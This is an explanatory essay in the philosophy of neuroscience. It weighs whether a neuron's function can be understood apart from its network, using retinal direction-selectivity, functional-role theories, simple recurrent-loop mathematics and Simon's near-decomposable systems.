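# Does Understanding a Neuron Require Modelling Its Network, and Can a Whole System Be Understood from Its Parts?

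## The question and the background it needs

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in a nervous system. Neuroscientists have learned much of what they know about neurons by recording from one at a time. This practice raises the old question of whether anyone can work out what a single neuron does without also working out what the network around it does. A related question is whether understanding every neuron in a brain would be enough to understand the brain.

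A type of neuron in the rat's brain provides a concrete example for both questions. Rats feel with their whiskers, and the barrel cortex, a patch of the brain's outer sheet, receives the signals. Large neurons in the fifth of the cortex's six layers send its output to regions deeper in the brain. When an experimenter deflects a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat, one of these neurons may fire. It fires about as soon as the neurons in layer 4, where most of the incoming signals arrive, and it responds to several different whiskers. Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026) report in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* that the source of these fast, broad responses stayed unclear for decades because experiments on living animals led to conflicting conclusions.

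Knowing what the neuron is for could mean knowing which whiskers make it fire, the rule by which it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, the difference its silence would make to the rat, or its job in the rat's sense of touch. A perfect recording, with every whisker tried and every response caught, would supply the first of these. It would not show which other neurons drove the cell or where on the cell their signals landed. Meulemeester and colleagues add that even a researcher who knew both would still have to work out how so elaborate a cell combines its inputs.

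### Neurons, units and networks

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching fibres called dendrites that collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The outgoing signal is a spike (or action potential), a brief electrical pulse. An axon meets another neuron at a synapse, usually a narrow gap that a chemical messenger crosses. Excitation pushes the receiving neuron towards firing a spike, and inhibition holds it back. The neuron fires when excitation outweighs inhibition by enough. A neuron that fired a few milliseconds ago is harder to fire again, so its output depends on its internal state as well as its inputs.

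The number of inputs to a neuron varies widely between species. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) puts it in the tens for the roundworm *C. elegans*. A fruit fly neuron has hundreds to thousands of input cells, and a mouse, monkey or human neuron has thousands to tens of thousands. A neuron in the cerebral cortex receives thousands of synaptic inputs every second, according to *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons* (Bast, Fruengel and colleagues, 2024).

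Artificial neural networks replace the cell with something far simpler. Each unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function $f$ to the sum:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A positive weight corresponds loosely to an excitatory synapse and a negative weight to an inhibitory one, while $b$ sets how easily the unit turns on. In the version that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced in the 1940s, $f$ is a threshold function that outputs 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a unit has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, both with weights of 1, and $b = -2$, it turns on only when both inputs are on. If $b = -1$ instead, either input is enough.

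Real neurons do much more than this. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, puts the processing capacity of one neuron at roughly that of an entire artificial network of the 1990s. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) similarly notes that dendrites contain subunits that respond nonlinearly, and that an artificial network can need several layers to imitate one detailed neuron accurately. How much of that detail matters is in dispute. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, reluctantly guess that dendrites do little to determine which algorithms a brain uses. This dispute is about how complicated the parts are. It doesn't settle whether they can be understood one at a time, because even a very complicated part might make sense on its own.

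Networks differ in whether signals can come back. In a feedforward network they cannot: one could line the neurons up so that each sends signals only to neurons further along. A recurrent network contains loops, so a neuron's output can return, directly or through other neurons, to influence its own input. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, shows how much a loop can change with a small simulated circuit. A source neuron excites an output neuron. It also excites an inhibitory neuron, which damps the output neuron. Without feedback, extra activity in the inhibitory neuron quiets the output, as one would expect. Parker then adds an excitatory connection from the output neuron back to the source. Now extra activity in the inhibitory neuron makes the output oscillate:

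1. The inhibitory neuron quiets the output neuron.
2. The quieter output neuron excites the source less.
3. The source therefore drives the inhibitory neuron less, and the inhibition lifts.
4. The output neuron recovers, excites the source again, and the cycle repeats.

The inhibitory neuron works in the same way in both circuits. What differs is a connection that does not touch it.

Loops also let activity outlast its cause. The psychologist Donald Hebb used this idea to explain how a brain can retain a stimulus after it has ended, and *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* traces his explanation to circuits that the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó had described.

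To model a network is to write these ingredients down and calculate what follows from them. The modeller specifies the neurons, the connections with their signs and strengths, and the rule by which each neuron turns input into output. Given a starting state and a stimulus, a computer then works out the activity of every neuron one step at a time. For a network of simple units, the calculation at each step is

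$$x_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + u_i(t)\Big)$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at time $t$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $u_i(t)$ stands for everything that sets unit $i$'s activity from outside the network, with $b$ included.

A simpler method is to keep the equation for only one neuron and fill in the activity of all the others from measurements. Meulemeester and colleagues supply their model whisker cells with input in roughly this way, using a map of the wiring and recordings from the other cell types. With this method, the modelled neuron cannot affect its own input. This doesn't matter in a feedforward network, where the real neuron couldn't do so either, but it might matter a lot in a recurrent one.

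### What Golgi and Cajal left open

The dispute over whether neurons stand alone began with their anatomy. In 1873 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi developed a stain that showed nerve cells in fine detail, and he came to believe that their axon branches join into one continuous net. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and saw separate cells. He published his first major work with it in 1888, according to *Cajal’s legacy in the digital era*. The two men shared the Nobel Prize in 1906 and lectured a day apart. Golgi (1906), in *The neuron doctrine*, called the net a nerve organ and said that none of the standard arguments for the neuron's independence would survive examination. Ramón y Cajal (1906), in *The structure and connexions of neurons*, replied that in twenty-five years he had not found one fact against his view that nerve cells touch without merging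 and that signals pass from the dendrites towards the axon and out along it. The electron microscope eventually settled the anatomical question in Cajal's favour by showing the gaps between cells, as Chang (2024) notes in *Bridging complexity through integrative systems neuroscience*.

Microscopy could not settle whether function belongs to single cells. Golgi examined three claims separately: that the neuron comes from a single embryonic cell, that it remains a separate cell in the adult, and that it is physiologically independent. He argued against the third on the grounds that nerve cells, "instead of working individually, act together". He also accepted that fibres lying close to one another could pass signals without fusing. Most of his physiology can therefore stand even if his nerve net is rejected.

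Cajal saw neurons as separate cells, but he also described how they affect one another. In the cerebellum, he described small cells that can each affect many of the large neurons called Purkinje cells, and side branches that link Purkinje cells in the same area into what he called a "dynamic ensemble". He also traced fibres running from the cortex back to the thalamus, the relay through which touch signals reach the cortex. These fibres look like the return half of a loop, but Cajal said that the science of his day could not establish what they were for.

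McGuire (2025), in *Thinking About Neuron Doctrines*, points out that the neuron doctrine, as Cajal's view became known, was at first mainly a claim about what nervous tissue consists of. The later idea that the neuron is the brain's unit of computation emphasises function more than the original debate did. McGuire also distinguishes a causal reading of the doctrine, that neurons are the most important causes of whatever function is at issue, from a methodological reading, that neuroscientists should organise their research around neurons. A researcher could follow the method while doubting the causal claim.

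The neuron doctrine can also support the view that neurons can't be understood in isolation. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* takes the doctrine to imply that a neuron's function is inextricably linked to its connections. Citing Cajal therefore does not settle the question.

### The isolation claim and the question of the whole

In this report, the isolation claim is the view that researchers can understand a neuron's function apart from its network, unless interactions between neurons dominate its behaviour.

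1. A neuron's output depends on the inputs that reach it and on its internal state.
2. An investigator can take those inputs as given, whatever produced them.
3. So an investigator can describe the neuron's function alone, unless interactions between neurons dominate.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, provided that "inputs" covers everything that reaches the cell, including chemicals from astrocytes. These are non-neuronal cells which, as McGuire notes, can release neurotransmitter into synapses and take it up again. The premise is easy to confuse with the stronger assumption that each input affects the output separately, without interacting with the other inputs. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* describes that assumption as a long-standing simplification. The isolation claim does not need it, because however the inputs combine on a neuron's dendrites, the output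 still depends only on those inputs and the state of the cell. The "unless" can apply only because of interactions between cells, not interactions between inputs within one cell.

Premise 2 describes a respectable method. An engineer tests an amplifier on a bench by feeding it known signals, and a physiologist can inject current into a neuron and observe its response. The premise looks weaker in a recurrent network, where the neuron's output helps produce the inputs that the investigator proposed to hold fixed.

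The conclusion can't be tested until two of its words, "function" and "dominate", are defined. If "function" means the rule that turns inputs into output, the premises nearly establish the conclusion by themselves. But it could also mean the neuron's job in the animal, which the premises barely cover. "Dominate" has no scale, so it is unclear how much interaction would be too much, or how to measure it.

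Neuroscientists still disagree about how much a single cell can reveal. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) holds that neurons in the circuits behind higher functions often have mixed responses that are hard to interpret from single-neuron activity alone, and that the organisation becomes clearer across a population. Whittington and Dorrell defend the study of single neurons. They argue that because brains must save energy and firing rates cannot fall below zero, the responses of individual cells can match the steps of a computation closely enough to identify it. This supports recording from single cells, but it gives less support than it might appear to for the claim that a neuron can be understood in isolation, because their inference also draws on the task and the kind of network the cell sits in.

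The question about wholes is whether researchers who understood every neuron and had the complete wiring would then understand the system. Parker reports the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between constitutive and explanatory reduction. Constitutive reduction holds that a system's functions reflect its parts and their properties, and Mayr thought it the least controversial kind. Explanatory reduction, which is more contentious, holds that one can explain the system's mechanisms from those details. The question about wholes concerns explanation, not whether a brain contains some further ingredient. Understanding the whole here means grasping, in a form compact enough to use, how it produces its behaviour, and being able to predict what would happen if something changed.

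Calling a property "emergent" does not settle the question either. Chang defines emergent properties as features that are not evident in the components in isolation, and that nobody can therefore predict by studying individual parts alone. By this definition, nobody could understand a brain by studying disconnected neurons, but it remains open whether someone could if they also had the wiring diagram.

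People often run the two questions together. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuron doctrine* (2017) presents the doctrine as the claim that neurons are the basic units of the nervous system, joined to the claim that understanding what they do is enough to understand the brain. The physiologist Horace Barlow had combined the same two ideas in 1972, in what he called a dogma, which moves from a way of describing one cell to a claim about the whole nervous system. He proposed that a description of the activity by which one nerve cell influences others, and of its response to their influence on it, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*).

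Answering one question may not settle the other. Someone might accept the isolation claim, obtain a correct description of each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, and still have no idea how they recognise a face together. Someone else might think that a neuron has no function worth naming outside its network, yet understand the network quite well through patterns of activity across thousands of cells, most of which are hard to understand individually. Artificial networks are unusually well suited to looking for the first situation, because the rule for each unit fits on one line and every weight can be inspected. If such a network remains puzzling, missing information about its parts cannot be the reason.

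## What a neuron does and what role it plays

The word "function" in the isolation claim has at least four senses:

- The input-output rule is how the neuron turns the inputs reaching it into output, with those inputs taken as given.
- Selectivity is which stimuli, actions or situations the neuron responds to when someone records from it in the working system. *Natural motion statistics unify direction computations* (2026) describes this as the main way in which vision researchers define what a circuit computes.
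- Causal contribution is the difference the neuron's activity makes to what the system does.
- Role is what the neuron does towards a stated capacity of the system that contains it, such as the capacity to keep the eyes on a moving scene.

A cell in the eye shows the difference between what a neuron does and the role it plays. Ganglion cells carry the output of the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. Some of them are direction-selective: they fire strongly when an image moves one way and weakly, or not at all, when it moves the opposite way. Suppose one of these cells fires most for rightward motion and sends its axon to a brain system that steadies the gaze. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the cell fires whenever excitation exceeds inhibition by at least 5 units. Motion in either direction brings it 10 units of excitation, but rightward motion brings 2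 units of inhibition and leftward motion brings 9. Excitation therefore exceeds inhibition by 8 units for rightward motion and by only 1 for leftward motion, so the cell fires only for rightward motion.

Swapping the inhibitory connections would make rightward motion bring 9 units of inhibition and leftward motion 2. The cell would follow the same rule, since it would still need a surplus of 5, but its selectivity would reverse. If its spikes still helped turn the eyes right, they would now do so while the scene drifted left instead of right. The cell's causal contribution would therefore change from steadying the gaze to disturbing it. The cell would also lose its role, because a correct account of how the animal steadies its gaze would no longer include this cell's firing as a help.

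The dependence on wiring in this imagined swap also occurs in real neurons. According to *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner* (2025), the exact connections between a direction-selective ganglion cell and the cells that give it input determine which direction it prefers. The same paper distinguishes ganglion cells that project to the gaze-steadying system from those that project to image-forming regions of the brain. Two cells could therefore prefer the same direction and still have different roles.

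### Cummins's definition of a role

The standard definition of a role comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that the heart's pumping explains how the larger system can move blood around the body. Earlier philosophers had mostly assumed that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there. Cummins objected that circulating blood doesn't explain why vertebrates have hearts, since an artificial pump would circulate it too.

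In the definition, $\phi$ and $\psi$ stand for activities. A part $X$ functions as a $\phi$ in a system $S$, relative to an account $A$ of $S$'s capacity to $\psi$, exactly when two conditions hold:

1. $X$ is able to $\phi$ in $S$.
2. $A$ is an appropriate and adequate explanation of how $S$ is able to $\psi$, and $X$'s ability to $\phi$ in $S$ is part of that explanation.

In the heart example, $X$ is the heart, $\phi$ is pumping, $S$ is the circulatory system and $\psi$ is carrying food, oxygen and wastes. The account $A$ lists what the parts can do and how they fit together: the heart pumps, the arteries convey, the kidneys filter and the valves keep the blood moving one way. The heart can pump, and $A$ relies on its pumping, so the heart functions as a pump.

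Cummins compares such an account to an explanation of an assembly line. The line can make its product because each worker can do one task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker can do many other things, but their function on the line is the ability that explains what the line produces.

The heart also makes a noise. Someone could truthfully explain the general noise of the circulatory system as the combined sounds of its parts, with the heart supplying the throb, and this would seem to make throbbing the heart's function. Cummins answers that some explanations of this kind are more informative than others. They are more informative when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's ability and different in type from it, and when it takes a complex organisation of the parts to produce the system's ability. The explanation of circulatory noise does badly on all three counts.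 Cummins accepts that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree. Brains do well by these standards if, as he hoped, psychologists can explain the ability to solve logic problems through parts that merely store ones and zeros.

Cummins's examples also separate a part's role from its causal contribution. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet under normal conditions the right kidney could do this alone. An experimenter who removed the left kidney and saw no change in the blood would be wrong to conclude that it had no role. Cummins thinks the same is true of mechanisms duplicated in the brain's two hemispheres.

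On the selected-effects account, which *Rethinking Biological Functions* contrasts with Cummins's, the heart's function is to pump because evolution favoured hearts that pumped. *Teleological Functions* (2021) instead defends the view that functions are contributions to goals. Disease is part of the motive for these alternatives, since a heart that cannot pump does not meet Cummins's first condition but still seems to be *for* pumping. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a notion of normal, proper function that differs from Cummins's original one, while *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* argues that an approach like Cummins's can accommodate dysfunction. The isolation claim gains little from any of these accounts, because each makes a neuron's role depend on something outside the cell, whether a containing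 system, the history of its ancestors or an organism's goals.

### Three ways to describe a part

In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) argues that Cummins left the idea of organisation too vague. Craver restricts "system" to mechanisms, which are sets of parts whose organised activities produce a regular change from a starting state to a finishing one. Stating a part's role in a mechanism means showing where it sits, when it acts and what it acts on. The heart, for example, has to sit between particular veins and arteries, and to fill and empty in the right order and at a suitable rate. The volume of a glass of gin doesn't depend on this kind of organisation, because it is just the sum of the volumes of its portions, however they are arranged.

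Craver then distinguishes three descriptions of what a part does. An isolated description covers what the part does by itself, in terms of what crosses its boundary, as in "the heart contracts". A contextual description gives the part's contribution to a larger mechanism, and can include more or less of the surroundings. "Expels blood" requires only blood, "pumps blood through the circulatory system" also requires vessels in the right arrangement, and "distributes oxygen and calories" requires oxygen and calories as well. A constitutive description covers what happens inside the part, such as the contractions of muscle fibres that make up the heartbeat. Craver's slogan for researchers, "Up for roles, down for mechanisms", means looking to the larger mechanism to find a part's role and inside the part to find how it works.

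For a neuron, the input-output rule is an isolated description, the role is a contextual one, and an account of the cell's ion channels and dendrites is constitutive. People can know one without knowing the others. In Craver's example, many people know that a spark plug makes sparks without knowing what the sparks do for the engine. Cummins's wording had left unclear whether a "function" was the ability itself or its place in the larger system. In later work discussed in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism* (Dewhurst and Isaac, 2021), Craver distinguished function as an input-output rule, as a contextual role, and as a matter of history.

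Even a description of a part in isolation relies on some knowledge of its context. A heart gives off heat and sound as well as contracting, so anyone who describes it as contracting has already picked out the output that matters for circulation. Likewise, a physiologist who counts a neuron's spikes and ignores its heat is relying on the knowledge that other neurons respond to spikes. But the physiologist only needs to know which output matters, which is much less than knowing what the network does with it.

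### Mentioning a network and simulating it

If a part has a role only relative to some capacity of the system that contains it, then nobody can state the role without mentioning that system. This holds however weakly the neurons interact. Even a neuron in a feedforward chain has its role only within that chain. The isolation claim, as stated, is therefore false for roles, and its "unless" clause is irrelevant.

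This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. William Harvey, who published his work on the circulation in 1628, could identify the heart as a pump without calculating the flow in every vessel. Similarly, we can say that a cell signals rightward motion to the system that steadies the gaze without simulating that system.

A claim about a part's role does need a correct account of the whole system, at least in outline. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, an earlier version of Dewhurst and Isaac's paper, gives the example of the ancient physician Galen, who mistook the heart's central wall for a filter because he wrongly believed that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste.

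How much detail the account needs depends on how precisely it describes the neuron's role. A rough sketch of the visual system is enough to support the claim that a neuron helps to steady the gaze. The claim that a neuron delays another cell's firing just long enough to cancel an echo would need measured connections and timings. If the circuit had loops, a simulation might be the only practical way to test the claim. So testing a claim about a neuron's role can require modelling the network, even though the model is not part of what the claim means.

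### Starburst cells and the direction of motion

Starburst amacrine cells, which supply much of the inhibition to direction-selective ganglion cells, are a harder test because even their selectivity depends on their surroundings. They have no axon, and their dendrites radiate from the cell body and release transmitter near the tips. In the rabbit, each square millimetre of retina contains up to six metres of these dendrites (Anderson 2015, *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*).

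Each dendrite responds most strongly to motion from the cell body towards its own tip. The dendrites of one cell point in all directions, so the cell as a whole has no preferred direction. Direction selectivity in this cell therefore has to be described for each dendrite rather than for the whole neuron.

Anderson describes three things that combine to make a dendrite selective:

1. Bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors, contact the dendrite in an order that matches their positions in the retina. An image moving outward excites one contact after another along the dendrite, and the excitation builds up towards the tip.
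2. Neighbouring starburst cells inhibit one another. Inhibition starts later than excitation and lasts longer, so whichever gets a head start tends to win. For inward motion the neighbour has usually responded already and its inhibition is in place. For outward motion the inhibition comes too late.
3. The dendrite is electrically separate from its siblings, and calcium channels in its membrane amplify the outward signal.

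Bipolar cells may also contribute through their timing. A 2014 study by Kim and colleagues, which Kohler (2015) describes in *Carving the Brain at its Joints*, found that one type of bipolar cell mostly contacts starburst dendrites near the cell body, while another type makes more of its contacts farther out. The inner type responds at least 50 milliseconds later. Suppose an image takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two zones. If it moves outward, it reaches the slow inner contacts first and the fast outer ones 50 milliseconds later, so the two signals arrive together. If it moves inward, they arrive 100 milliseconds apart. The bipolar cells themselves show little or no preference for direction.

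How much a neuron's neighbours matter depends on the visual scene. In *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016) disrupted the inhibition reaching starburst cells in mice. In the pathway that responds to light switching on, direction selectivity survived when an object moved across a uniform background but required the inhibition when the background was noisy. A researcher who had tested only uniform backgrounds might have concluded that the inhibition was irrelevant.

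The starburst cells' own role is just as hard to infer from their selectivity. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* (2023) recounts that when researchers destroyed these cells in mice and rabbits, the ganglion cells they inhibit lost their direction selectivity and the animals lost the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. Yet not all of the ganglion cells' selectivity is inherited from the starburst dendrites. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, made the dendrites non-directional in mice and found that the ganglion cells stayed remarkably selective. The starburst cells kept much of their role because they send the ganglion cells both excitation and inhibition through different patterns of connections, and the difference in timing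 between the two is enough to favour one direction.

### Anderson's argument and Kohler's reply

Anderson uses the starburst dendrite against the view that good explanations in neuroscience are always componential, meaning that they explain what a system does by its own parts and how those parts are organised. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The thing that is direction-selective is the dendrite.
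2. The mechanism that makes it selective includes bipolar cells and neighbouring starburst cells.
3. Those cells are not parts of the dendrite.
4. So a full explanation of the dendrite's selectivity cannot cite only the dendrite's parts.

Anderson thinks the ganglion cell is an even clearer case, because it seems to have no internal mechanism for direction selectivity. It can still fire in response to bipolar cells when the starburst cells are gone, but it no longer distinguishes one direction from the other. He calls the relation between such a cell and its surroundings an "enabling constraint". The surroundings make some outcomes of the cell's activity more likely than others, which gives the cell an ability it would otherwise lack.

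Kohler replies that researchers can redraw the boundary of the system that detects direction. If neighbouring cells turn out to be essential, then the whole circuit detects direction, rather than the dendrite, and the neighbours are parts of that circuit. He points out that in Kim and colleagues' computational model, several elements detect direction together and none does so by itself. Scientists often revise their view of what has an ability as they learn how the ability works, so there is nothing suspicious about doing so here.

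Anderson anticipates this move and raises several objections. Neuroscientists speak of direction-selective dendrites, and he thinks they mean this literally. The larger circuit also has no single preferred direction, since much the same cells make one dendrite prefer rightward motion and a neighbouring cell's dendrite prefer leftward motion. Finally, a dendrite remains direction-selective when drugs block the inhibition. The dendrite itself is plainly selective in that condition, and it would be odd if restoring some helpful inhibition meant that it only reflected the selectivity of something else.

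In his response to Kohler, *Functional Attributions and Functional Architecture* (2015), Anderson concedes that his extension of the componential view is "strictly speaking unnecessary", and that probably no example could force someone to abandon that view. He still objects that redrawing the boundary assigns abilities to larger and vaguer systems, and makes the componential view true by stipulation. He suspects that the choice between the approaches depends on what one expects of the brain. Someone who expects it to be nearly decomposable, with much stronger interactions within subsystems than between them, will find Kohler's approach natural.

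I think Anderson is right about the dendrite, but the isolation claim does not depend on that dispute. Both sides list the same causes and disagree about where to draw a line around them. Wherever they draw it, a full explanation of why the dendrite prefers outward motion has to cite other cells. But an investigator could feed the dendrite timed inputs and learn that it responds more to some sequences than to others, without knowing where those sequences came from. And explaining its selectivity requires modelling only a local circuit, not the rest of the retina or the brain.

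### Whether roles depend on the investigator's interests

On Cummins's definition, a part has a role only relative to a capacity that someone has chosen. Craver calls explanations by role "ineliminably perspectival" because they rest on a shared assumption that the capacity matters. To a doctor with a stethoscope, it makes sense to say that the heart is *for* making noises, though the idea otherwise seems absurd. The capacity does not have to be good for the organism, since heart disease also has mechanisms in which parts have roles.

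Critics want a fact about function that does not vary with anyone's interests, and on the selected-effects account, evolutionary history provides one. But *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* points out that two physically identical systems could then have different functions because their pasts differed. A physiologist studying how a circuit works now may find that hard to accept.

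Dewhurst and Isaac raise a different worry, that if functions are relative, so are the parts themselves. A grandfather clock has one set of relevant parts as a timekeeper and another as a doorstop. Their example from the brain is ephaptic coupling, in which the electric field that a group of neurons generates affects the firing of a single neuron. When one neuron signals to another across a synapse, the two are interacting parts on the same level. But if the first neuron also helps to generate a field that acts on the second, it is a component of something that interacts with the second neuron, and so belongs a level below that neuron. Dewhurst and Isaac conclude that there is no single correct hierarchy of parts and wholes, even for one small patch of tissue. Researchers still dispute how much these fields matter in healthy brains.

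If they are right, "the system that contains the neuron" may not refer to a single system. Roles would still not be a matter of opinion. An investigator's interests determine which capacity they ask about, but whether a given cell contributes to that capacity is a fact about the tissue. Starburst cells help adult animals detect the direction of motion. In the first days after a mouse is born, they also release the acetylcholine that drives waves of spontaneous activity across the retina, and *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits* links the emergence of direction selectivity to such early activity. A researcher interested in vision and one interested in development would give the same cell different roles, and could both be correct.

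## When interactions between neurons dominate

The isolation claim has an exception for neurons whose behaviour is dominated by interactions, but we don't yet have a way to measure how strongly interactions dominate. Two model neurons are enough to define such a measure. They also show why the result depends on which behaviour someone wants to explain.

### Two neurons in a loop

Suppose two neurons excite each other. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their steady levels of activity, $h_1$ and $h_2$ the inputs that reach them from outside the pair, and $w$ the strength of the connection in each direction. If each neuron simply adds up what it receives, then

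$$x_1 = h_1 + w\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = h_2 + w\,x_1$$

Now give the first neuron an outside input of 1 and the second none. The second equation becomes $x_2 = w\,x_1$. Putting this into the first gives $x_1 = 1 + w^2x_1$, and so

$$x_1 = \frac{1}{1-w^2}$$

Without the second neuron, the first would settle at 1. With $w = 0.1$ it settles at 1.01, so ignoring the second neuron gives an error of about 1 per cent. With $w = 0.9$ it settles at 5.26. The extra activity comes from signals travelling round the loop. An initial 1 returns as 0.81, the 0.81 returns as 0.66, and so on, and the series adds up to 5.26.

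Each neuron adds up whatever arrives in both cases. Even if $w$ counts as part of the receiving neuron, so that raising it changes that neuron's rule, the same contrast appears without any change to the first neuron's rule. If both connections start at 0.9 and we cut only the one from the first neuron to the second, the first neuron still adds its outside input to 0.9 times the second's activity. But its own activity falls from 5.26 to 1 because the second neuron has gone silent.

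This suggests measuring domination by raising $h_1$ slightly and comparing the rise in $x_1$ when the second neuron is free to react with the rise when its activity is held fixed. The rise is $1/(1-w^2)$ times as large when the second neuron is free, so the loop accounts for a share $w^2$ of that response. This share is 1 per cent at $w = 0.1$ and 81 per cent at $w = 0.9$. It depends only on $w$, but the threshold for calling it dominant is a convention. If the threshold is one half, interactions dominate in this pair once $w$ passes about 0.71.

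The same example shows a risk in modelling one neuron and taking the others' activity from recordings. At $w = 0.9$, a recording would show the second neuron's activity as 4.74. A model of the first neuron that used this value would fit perfectly, since $1 + 0.9 \times 4.74 = 5.26$. But if the outside input doubled to 2, the model would predict 6.26, because it still fixes the second neuron at 4.74, while the real neuron's activity would rise to 10.53.

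How much interactions matter also depends on which quantity needs explaining. At $w = 0.1$, they add only about 1% to the first neuron's activity but account for all of the second's, because the second neuron has no outside input. At $w = 0.9$, the loop raises the pair's total activity from 1 to 10 but shrinks the difference between the two neurons' activities from 1 to 0.53.

### From two neurons to many

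For a larger network, collect the activities into a list $x$, the outside inputs into a list $h$, and the connection weights $w_{ij}$ into a matrix $W$. The equations then have the same form as before, with $I$ standing for the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged:

$$x = h + Wx \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (I-W)\,x = h \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x = (I-W)^{-1}h$$

Each entry of $(I-W)^{-1}$ is the amount by which one neuron's activity rises for each unit of outside input to another, once every indirect effect has played out. If the effects fade as they travel, the inverse is also a sum over paths:

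$$(I-W)^{-1} = I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots$$

Here $I$ is the direct effect of the input, $W$ covers effects that cross one connection, $W^2$ covers effects that cross two, and so on. In a feedforward network no path returns to its starting point, so a neuron responds to its own outside input as it would alone, however strong the connections are. Most of its activity may still come from other neurons. A loop can also reduce a response. If one connection in the pair excites with a strength of 0.9 and the other inhibits equally strongly, the returning signal opposes the original and the first neuron settles at 0.55.

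The formula describes a steady state, and some networks never reach one. Suppose the network updates in steps, so that $x(t+1) = h + Wx(t)$, and let $e(t)$ be the gap between the current activity and the steady state. Subtracting the steady-state equation leaves

$$e(t+1) = We(t)$$

The gap shrinks to nothing from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of $W$ have a magnitude below 1. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a pattern that it does not otherwise change.) The original pair has eigenvalue $w$ for the pattern in which both neurons are equally active, and $-w$ for the pattern in which one rises as much as the other falls. The pair is therefore stable when $w$ lies between $-1$ and 1. At $w = 1.1$ the formula gives $x_1 = -4.76$, but the activity would actually grow with each trip round the loop until something outside the model stopped it, such as the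 limit on how fast a neuron can fire.

A common model of neurons that change continuously is $\tau\,dx/dt = -x + Wx + h$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly a lone neuron responds. The model is stable only if every eigenvalue of $W$ has a real part below 1, so it can remain stable with some strongly inhibitory loops that would make the stepwise version unstable.

### Simon's building

Nobody can write down $W$ for most brains, so it matters whether an investigator can safely ignore most of it. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a condition under which this is safe. He called a system decomposable if its subsystems are effectively independent, like the molecules of a very thin gas, and nearly decomposable if the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible.

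His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ greatly. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

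The mathematics uses a matrix of coefficients $r_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large coefficients in square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is at most some small number $\varepsilon$.

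Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, arranged so that each cubicle has one neighbour in its own room and one across the wall. With made-up rates per hour, the matrix is

$$\begin{array}{c|cc|cc} & A_1 & A_2 & B_1 & B_2\\ \hline A_1 & \cdot & 1 & 0.01 & 0\\ A_2 & 1 & \cdot & 0 & 0.01\\ \hline B_1 & 0.01 & 0 & \cdot & 1\\ B_2 & 0 & 0.01 & 1 & \cdot \end{array}$$

Suppose room A starts with two cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and room B with two at 12 and 8. After three hours, the cubicles in room A differ by about 0.02 degrees, while the rooms still differ by about 14. The difference between the rooms takes ten days to fall to roughly a tenth of a degree.

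Simon states two general results:

1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

In the building, the cubicles in each room first settle close to their average temperature, regardless of what happens in the other rooms. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) proved that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with a second, smaller system that has one variable for each subsystem.

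This result supports the isolation claim only if each neuron is like a room, but a neuron might equally be like a cubicle. If neurons within a local circuit interact strongly and circuits interact weakly, a researcher can study one circuit apart from the rest of the brain for a while, but the result doesn't justify studying one neuron apart from its circuit.

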